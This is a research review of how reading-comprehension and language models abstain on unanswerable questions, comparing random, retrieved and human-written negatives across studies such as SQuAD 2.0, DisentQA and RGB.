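Randomly drawn negatives also cost very little, whereas writing SQuAD 2.0's negatives would have cost at least $13,000 at the rates Rajpurkar's team paid. Levy's team spent about $1,250 on question templates, which a plain swap doesn't need. The other methods have requirements that many datasets can't meet. Rule-based editing needs a list of antonyms and a way to recognise names in the dataset's language. Substituting a name along a chain of evidence needs a record of which passage supports which step. Even with that record, Han and colleagues had to discard 125 of 463 MuSiQue candidates because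 changing the name in their control had altered how many words a passage shared with the question. A swap works on any set of questions with passages, including a company's own documents.

The cleaner labels of random negatives matter most when a model fails. If a model answers one of SQuAD 2.0's negatives, it may have misread the passage, drawn a reasonable inference or found an answer that the question's writer overlooked, and someone has to read the item to find out. If it answers "gravity" from the paragraph on oxygen, the answer did not come from the text, so the model either knew it already or made it up. We learn much less about how a model reads when it abstains on the oxygen paragraph, because it could do so just by noticing that the paragraph is about something else.

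## Does learning to reject one kind of negative carry over to another?

Random negatives are as easy to produce for training as for testing, so a developer might train a model on them. Whether the model then also rejects passages close to the question's topic depends on what it learns. Learning to check whether the passage supports an answer should help with every kind of negative, while learning to notice a change of subject helps only when the passage is off topic.

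In the experiments below, learning to reject one kind of negative only partly helped models reject another, and not always in the expected direction. Training on random negatives hardly helped a small model with SQuAD 2.0's human-written questions, and training on those questions did not reliably prepare models for much simpler ones.

### From random passages to human-written questions

Fu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on the answerable questions of SQuAD 1.1 plus negatives, changing how the negatives were made but keeping the model and the test the same. The test was SQuAD 2.0, where half of the questions are human-written negatives. The table shows averages over three training runs.

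| Negatives used in training | F1 on answerable questions | Abstention on human-written negatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 0.0% |
| Random passages | 91.3 | 3.4% |
| Retrieved passages | 85.5 | 43.1% |
| Retrieved passages and edited questions | 81.4 | 62.2% |
| SQuAD 2.0's own | 84.6 | 81.8% |

The model trained on random passages answered nearly all of the human-written negatives. Training on retrieved passages, which share many words with the question, helped much more, but the model then did worse on answerable questions.

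Training on random passages helped far more against an easier kind of negative. Fu and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-base on yes/no questions with random negatives and tested it on questions paired with retrieved passages. It abstained on 78.4% of those negatives, compared with 88.4% for a model trained on retrieved negatives. Random negatives closed 88% of the gap in overall score between training without negatives and training on the same kind of negative as the test, compared with 4% on SQuAD 2.0. One likely reason is that a retrieved passage is often about a different subject from the question, whereas SQuAD 2.0's writers had the passage in front of them when they wrote the question.

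The edited questions come from SCENE, the method Fu and colleagues proposed. It hides an average of 29% of the words in an answerable question and has another language model fill the gaps. For example, one question asked which state the *American Idol* contestant Chris Daughtry is from. The edit added a second name, Audrina Patridge, which isn't in the passage.

An edit does not always make a question unanswerable, so SCENE labels each edited question with the prediction of the model being trained, either an answer or "unanswerable". It discards the question if the prediction changed but a separate paraphrase detector finds no change in meaning, or if the prediction stayed the same and is wrong. This works only if the model can already abstain, so training starts with random or retrieved negatives.

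When the researchers removed the edited questions that still had answers and kept only those labelled unanswerable, abstention on the human-written negatives fell from 62.2% to 59.0%. They suggest that without the answerable edits, a model can learn to detect the edits themselves, the same artifact that Han and colleagues found in edited passages.

Fu and colleagues also checked whether a better threshold could replace training on negatives. They took the model trained without negatives and used the threshold that worked best on the SQuAD 2.0 test questions. It then abstained on 68.8% of the negatives, but its F1 on answerable questions fell from 91.5 to 40.2. The average of 54.5 is only slightly better than the roughly 50 a program gets by always abstaining.

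### From human-written questions to simple ones

Sulem and colleagues tested whether a model that can reject SQuAD 2.0's negatives also finds simpler ones easy to reject. They trained BERT-large on SQuAD 2.0, and it scored 80.96 F1 on that dataset's development set and abstained on 78.4% of the negatives there.

The new test had 734 questions about when or where an event happened, each with a single sentence as its context. The researchers took the sentences from a collection with labelled events, generated questions from the labels and checked them by hand. They edited some sentences to create two kinds of negative. For 250 questions, the sentence contains a plausible but wrong answer, as in "She went to Mexico after she lost her seat in the 1997 election", with the question "Where is the loss?" For another 246, the sentence contains no plausible answer, as in "He was arrested for his crimes",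 with the question "When was the arrest?" The remaining 238 questions are answerable.

BERT did badly on both kinds of negative. The table gives F1, which for negatives is the same as the abstention rate.

| Training | SQuAD 2.0 | Event questions: answerable | Negatives with a plausible answer | Negatives without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 only | 80.96 | 62.39 | 20.8 | 28.46 |
| Entailment with three labels, then SQuAD 2.0 | 81.92 | 71.68 | 46.40 | 75.61 |
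| Entailment with two labels, then SQuAD 2.0 | 82.60 | 78.13 | 26.00 | 47.15 |

After training on SQuAD 2.0 alone, BERT answered 72% of the questions paired with a sentence containing no time or place that could be the answer. It also did worse on the answerable questions than on those in SQuAD 2.0, so some of its errors came from the unfamiliar text and the stiff wording of questions like "Where is the loss?"

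Training first on textual entailment helped a lot. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Sulem and colleagues used MNLI, a dataset with about 393,000 sentence pairs. They see the "neither" label as the counterpart of "the text doesn't say". To test this, they repeated the training with only two labels, "contradiction" and "not contradiction". Most of the gain on negatives disappeared, which supports this view.

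The version with two labels nevertheless had the highest score on SQuAD 2.0. The three versions scored within 1.7 points of each other on that dataset, but differed by up to 47 points on the event negatives without a plausible answer. A developer who chose between them by SQuAD 2.0 score would have picked this version, which answered over half of those negatives.

Fu and colleagues later used the same event questions to test their own models, again averaging three runs.

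| Negatives used in training | F1 on answerable questions | Abstention with a plausible answer | Abstention without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Random passages | 78.0 | 46.3% | 76.3% |
| Retrieved passages | 65.4 | 68.1% | 86.9% |
| Retrieved passages and edited questions | 61.7 | 73.8% | 95.3% |
| SQuAD 2.0's own | 78.6 | 31.7% | 60.2% |

RoBERTa-base trained on SQuAD 2.0 abstained on 60.2% of the negatives without a plausible answer, about twice BERT-large's rate after training on the same data. The standard deviation over the three runs was 10.4 points, so a single training run does not reliably show how well this transfer works. Sulem and colleagues give one score for each version of BERT.

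Training on random passages prepared RoBERTa for the event questions better than training on SQuAD 2.0's negatives did. The two trained models did about equally well on answerable questions, so the difference isn't due to one of them abstaining more on everything. It is possibly because SQuAD 2.0's writers had to make sure the paragraph contained a plausible answer, so a model trained on their questions gets few examples where the context contains nothing of the right type. The model may also rely on clues in the writers' wording, such as "never", which the event questions don't have.

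Much of the benefit of training on random passages may come from setting the threshold. With a threshold chosen on the event questions, the model trained without negatives had an average F1 of 69.3, close to the 69.7 for the model trained on random passages. On SQuAD 2.0, the best threshold had helped very little.

### A model that failed on negatives it had trained on

A model can even fail on the kind of negative it trained on. In *DisentQA*, Neeman and colleagues trained T5, an 11-billion-parameter language model, on 85,540 questions from Natural Questions. Each question appeared with its original passage, with an empty context and with a random passage. The correct output for the last two was "unanswerable".

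On 1,365 test questions, the model answered 80.81% correctly when given the original passage. It abstained on every empty context but on only 27.69% of the random ones, so a test that used only empty contexts would have produced a perfect abstention score.

The researchers then added 30,653 passages with an altered fact to the training set. In one passage, Brazil replaces Ukraine as the country that borders Belarus and Romania, and the correct output is "Brazil". Abstention on random contexts rose to 99.34%, while accuracy on the original passages fell slightly, to 78.32%.

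The researchers looked for the cause in a related model, which gives one answer from the passage and another from memory. When trained without altered facts, this model abstained on 35.60% of the random contexts. In all 879 cases where it failed to abstain, its two answers were identical. Asked who won the 2018 women's Royal Rumble match, for example, it gave "Naomi" both times, though the winner was Asuka. The researchers conclude that the model copied its memorised answer into the place for the passage's answer. In 176 of the 879 cases, however, both answers came from the unrelated passage.

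This would explain why altered facts help. The answer a model remembers usually matches the one in an original passage, so the model can do well without separating the two. When the passage is altered so that they differ, the model has to use the text to answer correctly.

Results for a smaller T5 with 770 million parameters fit this explanation. Trained in the same way to give two answers, it abstained on 63.81% of the random contexts, far more often than the larger model. With an empty context, it also answered fewer questions correctly from memory, 14.43% compared with 25.35% for the larger model. A model with less to copy should make this mistake less often. According to the paper's main text, the larger models do better in all cases, but this result in its appendix is an exception.

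The explanation is incomplete because random contexts made up a third of the training examples, and a model that answered them from memory would have been wrong on every one. One possible cause is that the researchers tested the saved version of each model that did best on original passages, which may not have been the best at abstaining. They also trained each model only once, so chance may have contributed.

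The 27.69% figure is also in doubt, because the paper gives the same number as the accuracy of a different model that answers without any passage. One of the two could be a copying error. The failure is still real, because the 879 mistakes that the researchers examined match the related model's rate of 35.60%.

### Training on empty contexts

Zhang and colleagues tested whether negatives with empty contexts can replace negatives with real passages in training. They trained small classifiers on the internal states of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, without retraining the models themselves. The classifiers use the numbers each model has computed by the end of the prompt to estimate the probability that the passage contains the answer.

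The researchers trained one classifier on unanswerable questions with their original passages and another on the same questions with the passages deleted, using the same answerable examples for both. They then calibrated both classifiers, adjusting their scores to give accurate probabilities, on the same set of questions with passages. This should have corrected the threshold if a misplaced threshold was the only problem caused by training on empty contexts.

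They compared the classifiers by Brier loss, which measures the quality of probabilities. For n questions, where pᵢ is the estimated probability that question i is answerable and yᵢ is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't,

Brier loss = (1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

An estimate of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum if the question is answerable and 0.81 if it is not, so confident mistakes add the most. Always estimating 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25. Exaggerated estimates can't lower a classifier's expected loss. If a question has a true probability q of being answerable, an estimate of p has an expected loss of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q.

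The table shows the results on questions from new SQuAD articles and new RepLiQA documents, along with AUROC, which measures ranking alone.

| Dataset and model | Brier loss, trained with passages | Brier loss, trained on empty contexts | AUROC, with passages | AUROC, empty contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, Qwen | 0.088 | 0.106 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| SQuAD 2.0, Gemma | 0.099 | 0.121 | 0.934 | 0.904 |
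| RepLiQA, Qwen | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| RepLiQA, Gemma | 0.042 | 0.064 | 0.992 | 0.978 |

Training with passages gave better probabilities in all four cases, even after calibration. Calibration could not improve the ranking, because it does not change which questions score higher. For Qwen on SQuAD 2.0, an unanswerable question outranked an answerable one in 7.7% of pairs after training on empty contexts and in 5.3% after training with passages.

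Zhang and colleagues also split the Brier loss into two parts, one due to badly calibrated probabilities and the other to how well the classifier distinguishes the two kinds of question. For Qwen on SQuAD 2.0, the difference in loss was 0.018, of which about 0.015 came from how well the classifier distinguished the questions and 0.002 from calibration.

Testing the second classifier only on more empty contexts would have missed the problem. Across eight combinations of model and layer (the stage of processing at which the classifier reads the state), AUROC on empty contexts was always between 0.998 and 1.000, while on negatives with their passages it ranged from 0.534, close to guessing, to 0.924. The scores on empty contexts therefore gave almost no information about which layer to use.

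The difference also affected the answers users would get. The researchers had Qwen answer SQuAD 2.0's development questions, then let each classifier veto answers it classified as unsupported. The classifier trained on empty contexts vetoed 864 answers to negatives but also 1,060 exactly correct answers, lowering the overall F1 from 81.51 to 78.71. The one trained with passages vetoed 762 answers to negatives and 558 exactly correct ones, raising F1 from 81.51 to 82.70, though that gain is small enough that it could be due to chance.

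On RepLiQA, the advantage of keeping the passages is weak evidence of reading, because even the word-counting classifier improved, from a Brier loss of 0.099 with empty contexts to 0.041 with passages. Word counts hardly predict SQuAD 2.0's labels, so the results there are better evidence.

The advantage also didn't hold in every case. After training on empty contexts, a simpler classifier on Gemma did slightly better on SQuAD 2.0, with a loss of 0.108 against 0.111, when the researchers combined its score with the model's own probability of abstaining. Deleting a passage removes both its content and its length, so the experiment can't show which matters.

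### Carrying a judgment to another dataset

The simpler classifier comes from Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. It averages a language model's internal states, h, over answerable examples and over unanswerable ones, and subtracts:

d = mean(h for answerable) − mean(h for unanswerable)

The result, d, is a direction in the space of internal states. A new question with internal state h gets the score d · h, which is higher when h lies further towards the answerable side. According to Zhang and colleagues, Lavi and colleagues compared this method with ordinary trained classifiers on four datasets. Resetting the threshold for a new dataset improved the results there without changing the direction.

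*You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) compared such a direction with two ways of training Qwen2.5-7B to make the judgment. One added a small network that changes the model's internal states, and the other used LoRA, which trains a small set of adjustments to the model's weights. The comparison used SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and two versions of MuSiQue, each with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The table shows how often each method correctly judged whether the context was sufficient.

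| Method | Tested on the dataset used for training | Tested on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, with no training | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Added network | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRA | 91.2% | 68.9% |

LoRA was the best method on the dataset it was trained on, but on new data it did worse than asking the model. After training on RepLiQA, it was right 99.7% of the time on RepLiQA and 69.4% of the time on SQuAD 2.0, where asking the model was right 85.6% of the time. LoRA may have learned the wording that reveals RepLiQA's unanswerable questions, which would not help on other datasets.

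The direction lost only 2.3 points on average. However, nearly all of its lead over asking the model came from MuSiQue, where the model did poorly when asked. On SQuAD 2.0, directions from the other three datasets scored 83.7–85.2%, slightly below the 85.6% from asking the model.

The comparison also favours the direction, because the researchers reset its threshold for each new dataset but not the thresholds of the trained methods. When Luo and colleagues recalibrated a similar trained network in a later experiment, its accuracy on new data rose by 6 to 8 points. They concluded that the threshold had caused most of its drop in accuracy on that data.

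They reset the threshold to the median score of the new questions, which needs no labels but assumes that half of the questions are unanswerable. This would not work in many real settings. If only 10 of 100 questions were unanswerable, the system would still abstain on 50, including at least 40 of the 90 answerable ones, a false abstention rate of at least 44%.

### From replaced text to missing sentences

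Luo and colleagues also made negatives from two multiple-choice tasks. In αNLI, a model reads two observations and chooses the more likely explanation, and in HellaSwag, it chooses how a scene continues. They made the context insufficient by replacing it with unrelated text, so these negatives are much like random ones.

On Qwen2.5-7B, a direction built from the HellaSwag items ranked SQuAD 2.0's questions with an AUROC of 0.930, almost equal to the 0.932 for a direction built from SQuAD 2.0. The direction from αNLI reached 0.805. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the HellaSwag and αNLI directions both reached only 0.648, compared with 0.863 for SQuAD 2.0's own direction. The average AUROC across all pairs of different datasets was 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.88 for the larger.

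Random negatives seem to succeed here in larger models, but another of their tests had the opposite result. They applied the direction from αNLI to RepLiQA documents. AUROC was 0.98–1.00 when unrelated text replaced the document, but only 0.56–0.68 at every model size when they deleted just the sentence containing the answer. Some questions may have remained answerable because the document gave the answer twice, but this would have to be very common to explain such a large drop. The direction was therefore probably responding mainly to whether the text was on topic.

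The deletion test is stricter than SQuAD 2.0 in one respect. Each question appears both with and without its answer in the document, so a model can't use the wording to predict whether the question is answerable. SQuAD 2.0 uses different questions for the two cases. The deletion also changes only one sentence in a document of about 1,000 words, which may barely alter the model's internal state.

### Which results are comparable?

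The table compares the main transfer results with the results of training on the same kind of negative as the test, if the researchers measured the latter. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Training negatives | Test negatives | Measure | Result | Trained on the test's kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | Retrieved passages, yes/no questions | Abstention | 78.4% | 88.4% |
| Random passages | Human-written questions | Abstention | 3.4% | 81.8% |
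| Human-written questions | Event questions without a plausible answer | Abstention | 28.5% (BERT), 60.2% (RoBERTa) | – |
| Empty contexts | Human-written questions | AUROC (Qwen) | 0.923 | 0.947 |
| Replaced text (HellaSwag) | Human-written questions | AUROC (Qwen) | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| Replaced text (αNLI) | Answer sentence deleted | AUROC (Qwen) | 0.56–0.68 | – |

The 3.4% and the 0.930 both come from replacing the text in training and testing on SQuAD 2.0. They can both be right because abstention depends on a threshold and AUROC does not. RoBERTa may have been less confident on the human-written negatives than on answerable questions, but still too confident to abstain. Fu and colleagues did not report the best threshold for the model trained on random passages, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

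Zhang and colleagues found a large gap between ranking and abstention in a smaller experiment with short scenarios. One question asked whether a teenager or a middle-aged man found new technology too exhausting. A classifier trained on scenarios with and without the sentence that gives the answer ranked the two versions of new scenarios almost perfectly, even when an irrelevant sentence replaced the missing one. But with its original threshold, its balanced accuracy was 0.638 for Qwen and 0.589 for Gemma. A new threshold raised these to 0.898 and 0.920.

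The models also differ in size. Fu and colleagues used a small model from 2019, while the best results for replaced text come from one with 7 billion parameters. Luo's smaller Qwen did much worse on the same transfer, so size may explain part of the disagreement.

Some tests change the dataset along with the kind of negative. When BERT was trained on SQuAD 2.0 and tested on the event questions, the test had new subjects, shorter contexts and differently worded questions as well as new negatives. Fu's tests on SQuAD 2.0 and Zhang's comparison avoid this by using SQuAD material for both training and testing.

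A high abstention rate on a new kind of negative can also come from a model that abstains too readily. The RoBERTa model trained on retrieved passages and edited questions abstained on 95.3% of the event questions without a plausible answer, the highest rate in Fu's main comparison. But its F1 on the answerable event questions was 61.7, 25 points lower than that of the model trained without negatives.

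## Do language models abstain when the passage is swapped for a random one?

Most people who use a language model rely on an instruction in the prompt, rather than training, to make it abstain. Given such an instruction, language models from 2023 and 2024 abstained on nearly all SQuAD questions when the passage came from another document. They abstained far less often when there was no passage, and never on one set of yes/no questions with random passages.

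These results come from a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, who gave six models questions from four datasets. The prompts told the models to answer "Unanswerable" when they were not sure. The questions came from a tenth of the SQuAD 2.0 test set and from three scientific datasets. PubmedQA has yes/no questions derived from the titles of medical papers, BioASQ has yes/no questions written by biomedical experts, and QASPER has questions written by experts about computer science papers. Each model answered every question with the question's own passage, with no passage, with the passage from another question chosen at random, and with the question's own passage plus a random one.

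The table shows how often the models abstained on the answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions.

| Model | Right passage | No passage | Random passage | Right passage plus a random one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 40.0% | 100.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.7% | 40.8% | 99.2% | 5.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.8% | 13.3% | 84.1% | 1.0% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4.4% | 95.6% | 99.8% | 3.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 44.7% | 59.5% | 99.5% | 67.5% |
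| Vicuna 13B | 21.1% | 49.4% | 94.9% | 29.3% |

GPT-4o had a false answer rate of zero on these random negatives, and only Mistral-7B answered many of them (16%). Llama 2's result is less impressive because it also abstained on 45% of the questions when the passage contained the answer.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and Flan-T5 abstained when they had only unrelated text, but adding a random passage to the right one hardly affected them.

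The same models did much worse on SQuAD 2.0's human-written negatives. With the original passages, GPT-3.5 abstained on 53.3% of these questions and GPT-4o on 83.5%. With random passages, the rates on the same questions rose to 99.2% and 99.8%. Random negatives alone would have made the two models look about equally good at abstaining.

### Why Mistral's score went up

Mistral-7B's overall F1 on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 38.5 to 43.1 when random passages replaced the right ones. The score can rise even without the right passages because half of these questions are negatives, and a model gets full credit for abstaining on a negative whatever the passage.

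Since the overall score is then the average of F1 on the answerable questions (A) and the abstention rate on the negatives, we can work out A:

right passages: A = 2 × 38.5 − 24.9 = 52.1

random passages: A = 2 × 43.1 − 84.2 = 2.0

Mistral lost about 50 points on the answerable questions and gained 59 on the negatives, which it had mostly answered before. Its overall score rose by half the difference, 4.6 points, but is still below the roughly 50 that a program gets by always abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on almost every question when the passages were random, and its score fell from 82.6 to 50.0.

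A model's accuracy can also rise because it abstains less. On PubmedQA, adding a random passage to the right one raised Vicuna's accuracy by 4.8 points, while its abstention rate on answerable questions fell from 61.8% to 50.8%.

### Exceptions on the scientific datasets

The next table gives the abstention rates on answerable questions from the other three datasets.

| Model | PubmedQA, no passage | PubmedQA, random | BioASQ, no passage | BioASQ, random | QASPER, no passage | QASPER, random |
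|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 100.0% | 45.7% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.0% | 100.0% | 36.4% | 0.0% | 88.8% | 81.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5% | 100.0% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 83.6% | 70.2% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.0% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 67.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30.3% | 96.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 20.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 88.5% | 99.3% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 74.0% |

On BioASQ, random passages led the models to answer "no". When asked about a link between a defective gene and delayed development, GPT-3.5 answered "yes" without a passage and "no" with a random one. For five of the six models, accuracy fell from at least 94% to 33–35%. This could be because they answered "no" almost every time and "no" was correct for about a third of the questions, but Wen and colleagues don't report how often "no" was correct.

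They say this drift towards "no" needs further investigation. The yes/no format alone cannot explain it, because PubmedQA also has yes/no questions and the models abstained on over 90% of those. The prompt is a more likely cause. The PubmedQA prompt listed "Unanswerable" as one of three permitted answers. The BioASQ prompt limited the models to "yes" or "no", but then included an instruction to answer "Unanswerable" if they were not sure, so a model that was not sure could not follow both instructions.

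Wen and colleagues tested a prompt without the yes/no instruction, but reported the results only for questions with no passage. On BioASQ, removing the instruction raised Flan-T5's abstention rate from 0% to 80.0%, Llama 2's from 2.8% to 55.7% and Vicuna's from 10.7% to 54.2%, but lowered GPT-3.5's from 36.4% to 29.3%. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) also finds that the listed options affect abstention. In a multiple-choice reading test with correct answers removed, printing a "none" option lowered every model's false answer rate but raised the false abstention rate of ten of the eleven models.

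Some of the "no" answers may also have been refusals. The scoring program sorted each reply into "yes", "no" or "unanswerable" by its first words, so it could have counted a reply that began "No information is given" as "no". This is a guess, but an abstention rate of exactly zero for six models is odd enough to justify reading the replies.

QASPER is a different kind of exception, because five of the six models abstained less with random passages than with no passage, by 1 to 13 points. Wen and colleagues write that the models abstained much more with random passages, but their own figures contradict this. Many QASPER questions make no sense without the paper, such as whether "they" evaluated something separately, so a missing passage is a strong reason to abstain. As with SQuAD's vague questions, a random passage may seem to answer them.

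With random passages, Llama 2 abstained on only 20.0% of the answerable QASPER questions, compared with 99.5% on SQuAD 2.0. Only the SQuAD prompt asked for the exact answer and nothing more, so Llama 2 may have written longer refusals on QASPER that the scoring missed. It may also have simply answered the questions.

### Why would a random passage prompt more abstention than none?

On SQuAD 2.0, all six models abstained more with a random passage than with no passage, and for GPT-4o the difference on answerable questions was 60 points. Monteiro and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their invented documents. The fine-tuned model in *DisentQA* abstained more with no passage than with a random one.

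Wen and colleagues do not explain this difference. When the passage was removed from the human-written negatives, GPT-4o's abstention rate fell from 83.5% to 66.9%, and the rates for Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral-7B also fell. The researchers suggest that the related passage had confused the models and that removing it made them more likely to answer.

They also read samples of GPT-3.5's failures to abstain. The answerable SQuAD questions in these samples were general or could be answered from memory, such as which German poet was descended from Huguenots. About half of the negatives were very open-ended, like "What effect do technologies and resources generate?" Others named something famous. For example, the model answered "Lake Constance" when asked which lake contains part of the Rhine Falls, although no lake contains any part of the falls.

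The instruction was to abstain when unsure, so a model could follow it and still answer from memory when the text lacked the answer. Without a passage, GPT-4o attempted 60% of the answerable SQuAD questions. Its overall score of 46.6 implies an F1 of about 26 on all the answerable questions, or about 44 on those it attempted, so it clearly got some right from memory. With random passages, it gave none of those correct answers. That is a failure on the two-source view, which Shaier and colleagues take.

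The model has the same knowledge in both conditions, so something else must have made it stop using that knowledge. Later research suggests some possible explanations, but none of it directly tests the cause in Wen's experiment.

The wording of the prompt is one possible explanation. When Wen and colleagues supplied a random passage, they instructed the model to answer "using the following documents". They dropped those words when there was no passage, which made the question look more like a quiz. Models may have treated the mention of documents as an instruction to answer only from them.

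QASPER allows a partial check because its unanswerable questions come with an empty context. In the condition meant to supply the original passage, the models received a prompt that mentioned documents but contained none. The table compares this condition with the others on the same questions.

| Model | Empty context, prompt mentions documents | Random passage, prompt mentions documents | Empty context, prompt doesn't mention documents |
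|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.6% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.2% | 94.7% | 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 84.8% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 87.0% | 86.1% | 84.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30.9% | 48.7% | 34.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 57.0% | 91.5% | 77.7% |

With the same prompt, adding a random passage increased abstention for five of the six models, and by a lot for Vicuna and Llama 2, so the passage itself had an effect. Dropping the mention of documents from the prompt also increased abstention for five models, the opposite of what the quiz explanation predicts. However, these results come from only about 145 questions, and the wording of the yes/no instruction also changed slightly.

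Other experiments show that models can abstain very reliably without a passage if the prompt calls for it. Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, removed the evidence from a fact-checking task but still asked for answers based on evidence, and Qwen3-8B replied "not enough information" every time. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a test of 100 questions without any context. GPT-4o answered all of them when it wasn't instructed to abstain and none when it was, while GPT-3.5 answered 38 despite the instruction. GPT-4o's 40% abstention rate on SQuAD without passages is therefore probably due more to the instruction and the questions than to an inability to abstain.

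Even the word a model is asked to abstain with can affect how often it abstains. When Wen and colleagues asked for "Maybe" instead of "Unanswerable", Vicuna's abstention rate on PubmedQA without passages dropped from 89.5% to 9.0%.

Text in the prompt may also interfere with what a model remembers. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) examines 200 questions that Llama 3.1 70B could answer alone but got wrong after receiving additional information. In 93.5% of these cases, the model relied solely on the text, although the prompt told it to use its own knowledge as well. The text was related to the question, so these cases are only loosely comparable to random passages. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison. The models it tested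 often refused questions they could answer alone when all the passages they received were irrelevant, though these passages were search results that resembled the question.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked inside models for the cause of such interference. They measured the logit, which is the score a model gives each possible next word before turning the scores into probabilities. Putting "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the score of "Berlin" by 2.3. Since e^(−2.3) ≈ 0.10, the odds of "Berlin" against any word whose score stayed the same fell to about a tenth of their earlier value. The single word "Calculator" lowered the score by only 0.2.

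The model still had its information about Germany. Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the problem to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. These heads shifted some of their attention from the question to the unrelated sentence and contributed less to the right answer. Blocking about ten heads per model from reading the unrelated text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. If a random passage weakens the remembered answer in this way, "Unanswerable" could become the more likely output. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Kukreja and colleagues measured accuracy, not abstention.

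### Does the topic of the passage matter?

*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) reports that models handle irrelevant text worse when it is on the question's topic. The paper covers T5 and PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters, and distinguishes "easy" irrelevant contexts, usually about another subject, from "hard" ones on the same topic. In one hard example, the question is how British art survived in Normandy, and the passage says that Norman art survives in Britain as stonework and metalwork. A T5 model answered "stonework and metalwork".

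Li and colleagues say that irrelevant contexts interfered strongly with the models, especially contexts on the same general topic as the question. Their robustness figures cover only hard contexts, taken from SQuAD 2.0's negatives, so they don't show how much more these interfered than other irrelevant contexts. The figures also measure how often a model avoided copying from the passage, rather than how often it abstained. A reply passed if fewer than half of its words, excluding common ones, appeared in the passage, so a model could also pass by answering from memory. Larger models were not clearly better at avoiding copying.

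*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) does compare the two kinds of context. It tested four open-weight models (Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and Ministral 3 14B) on 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The prompt told the models to use only the passages provided. For the negatives, the researchers removed the passage with the answer and everything from the same part of the law book, then supplied ten other passages from the book.

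The models abstained 95.0% of the time when the ten passages were random, but only 74.0% of the time when BM25 retrieved them because they shared words with the question. All the passages came from one book on criminal law, so even the random ones were closer in subject to the question than an encyclopedia paragraph on another topic.

The models also abstained when they should have answered. Given only the passage with the answer, they attempted 81.2% of the questions, and adding nine random passages lowered this to 78.5%. Franzone and colleagues pool the results of all four models, so one model could account for most of the 20 false answers among the 400 responses to random passages.

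No one appears to have published a comparable test with random passages for the strongest closed models of 2026. Recent tests of closed models use harder negatives. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 614 questions that physicians had written before seeing the reports. The reports did not answer 154 of these questions. False answer rates on those 154 ranged from 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 26.0% for DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout. Claude Opus 5 answered 16.2% of them and had the lowest false abstention rate, 5.7%. Each report was about the right patient, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would handle a random report.

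Sinha and McDonald also tried to improve abstention by adding an example of an unanswerable question to a prompt that already had two answerable ones. Across the 13 models, this prevented a net 55 false answers, most of them from a single model. But it also removed 272 answers to answerable questions, about three-quarters of which had an F1 score of at least 0.5.

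## Do they abstain when retrieved passages lack the answer?

A search system ranks passages by how well they match the question and gives the model the top few, whether or not any of them contains the answer. If the answer isn't in the collection, or its passage ranks too low, the model gets the closest passages that remain. These are hard negatives because they are usually related to the question but don't answer it. Every retrieval system produces them in normal use, without a tester having to construct them.

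In an example from Chen and colleagues, a search for the winner of the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature returns reports on the 2021 prize, so the passages contain a plausible but wrong answer. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone asking what the AC button on a calculator stands for. The search finds Wikipedia's article on calculators, which doesn't explain the button.

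How often retrieved passages lack the answer depends on the collection and the questions. The search in *DeclineCraft* missed the source passage for 54% of the answerable questions. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started from 491 real queries in the logs of Chinese companies. It includes 486 unaltered sets of search results, of which only 12 (2.5%) lacked the evidence needed for an answer. The researchers had filtered the queries first, so this rate is only a rough guide to how often the companies' searches failed.

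### Early tests with search results

Chen and colleagues ran one of the first tests of this kind in 2023, as part of their Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB). They had ChatGPT write questions about recent news, which the models were unlikely to know from training. They then searched Google for each question, cut the pages into chunks and kept the 30 that matched best. In the test they call "negative rejection", they gave each model five chunks without the answer. They instructed the model to reply with a set sentence about insufficient information if the chunks did not contain the answer.

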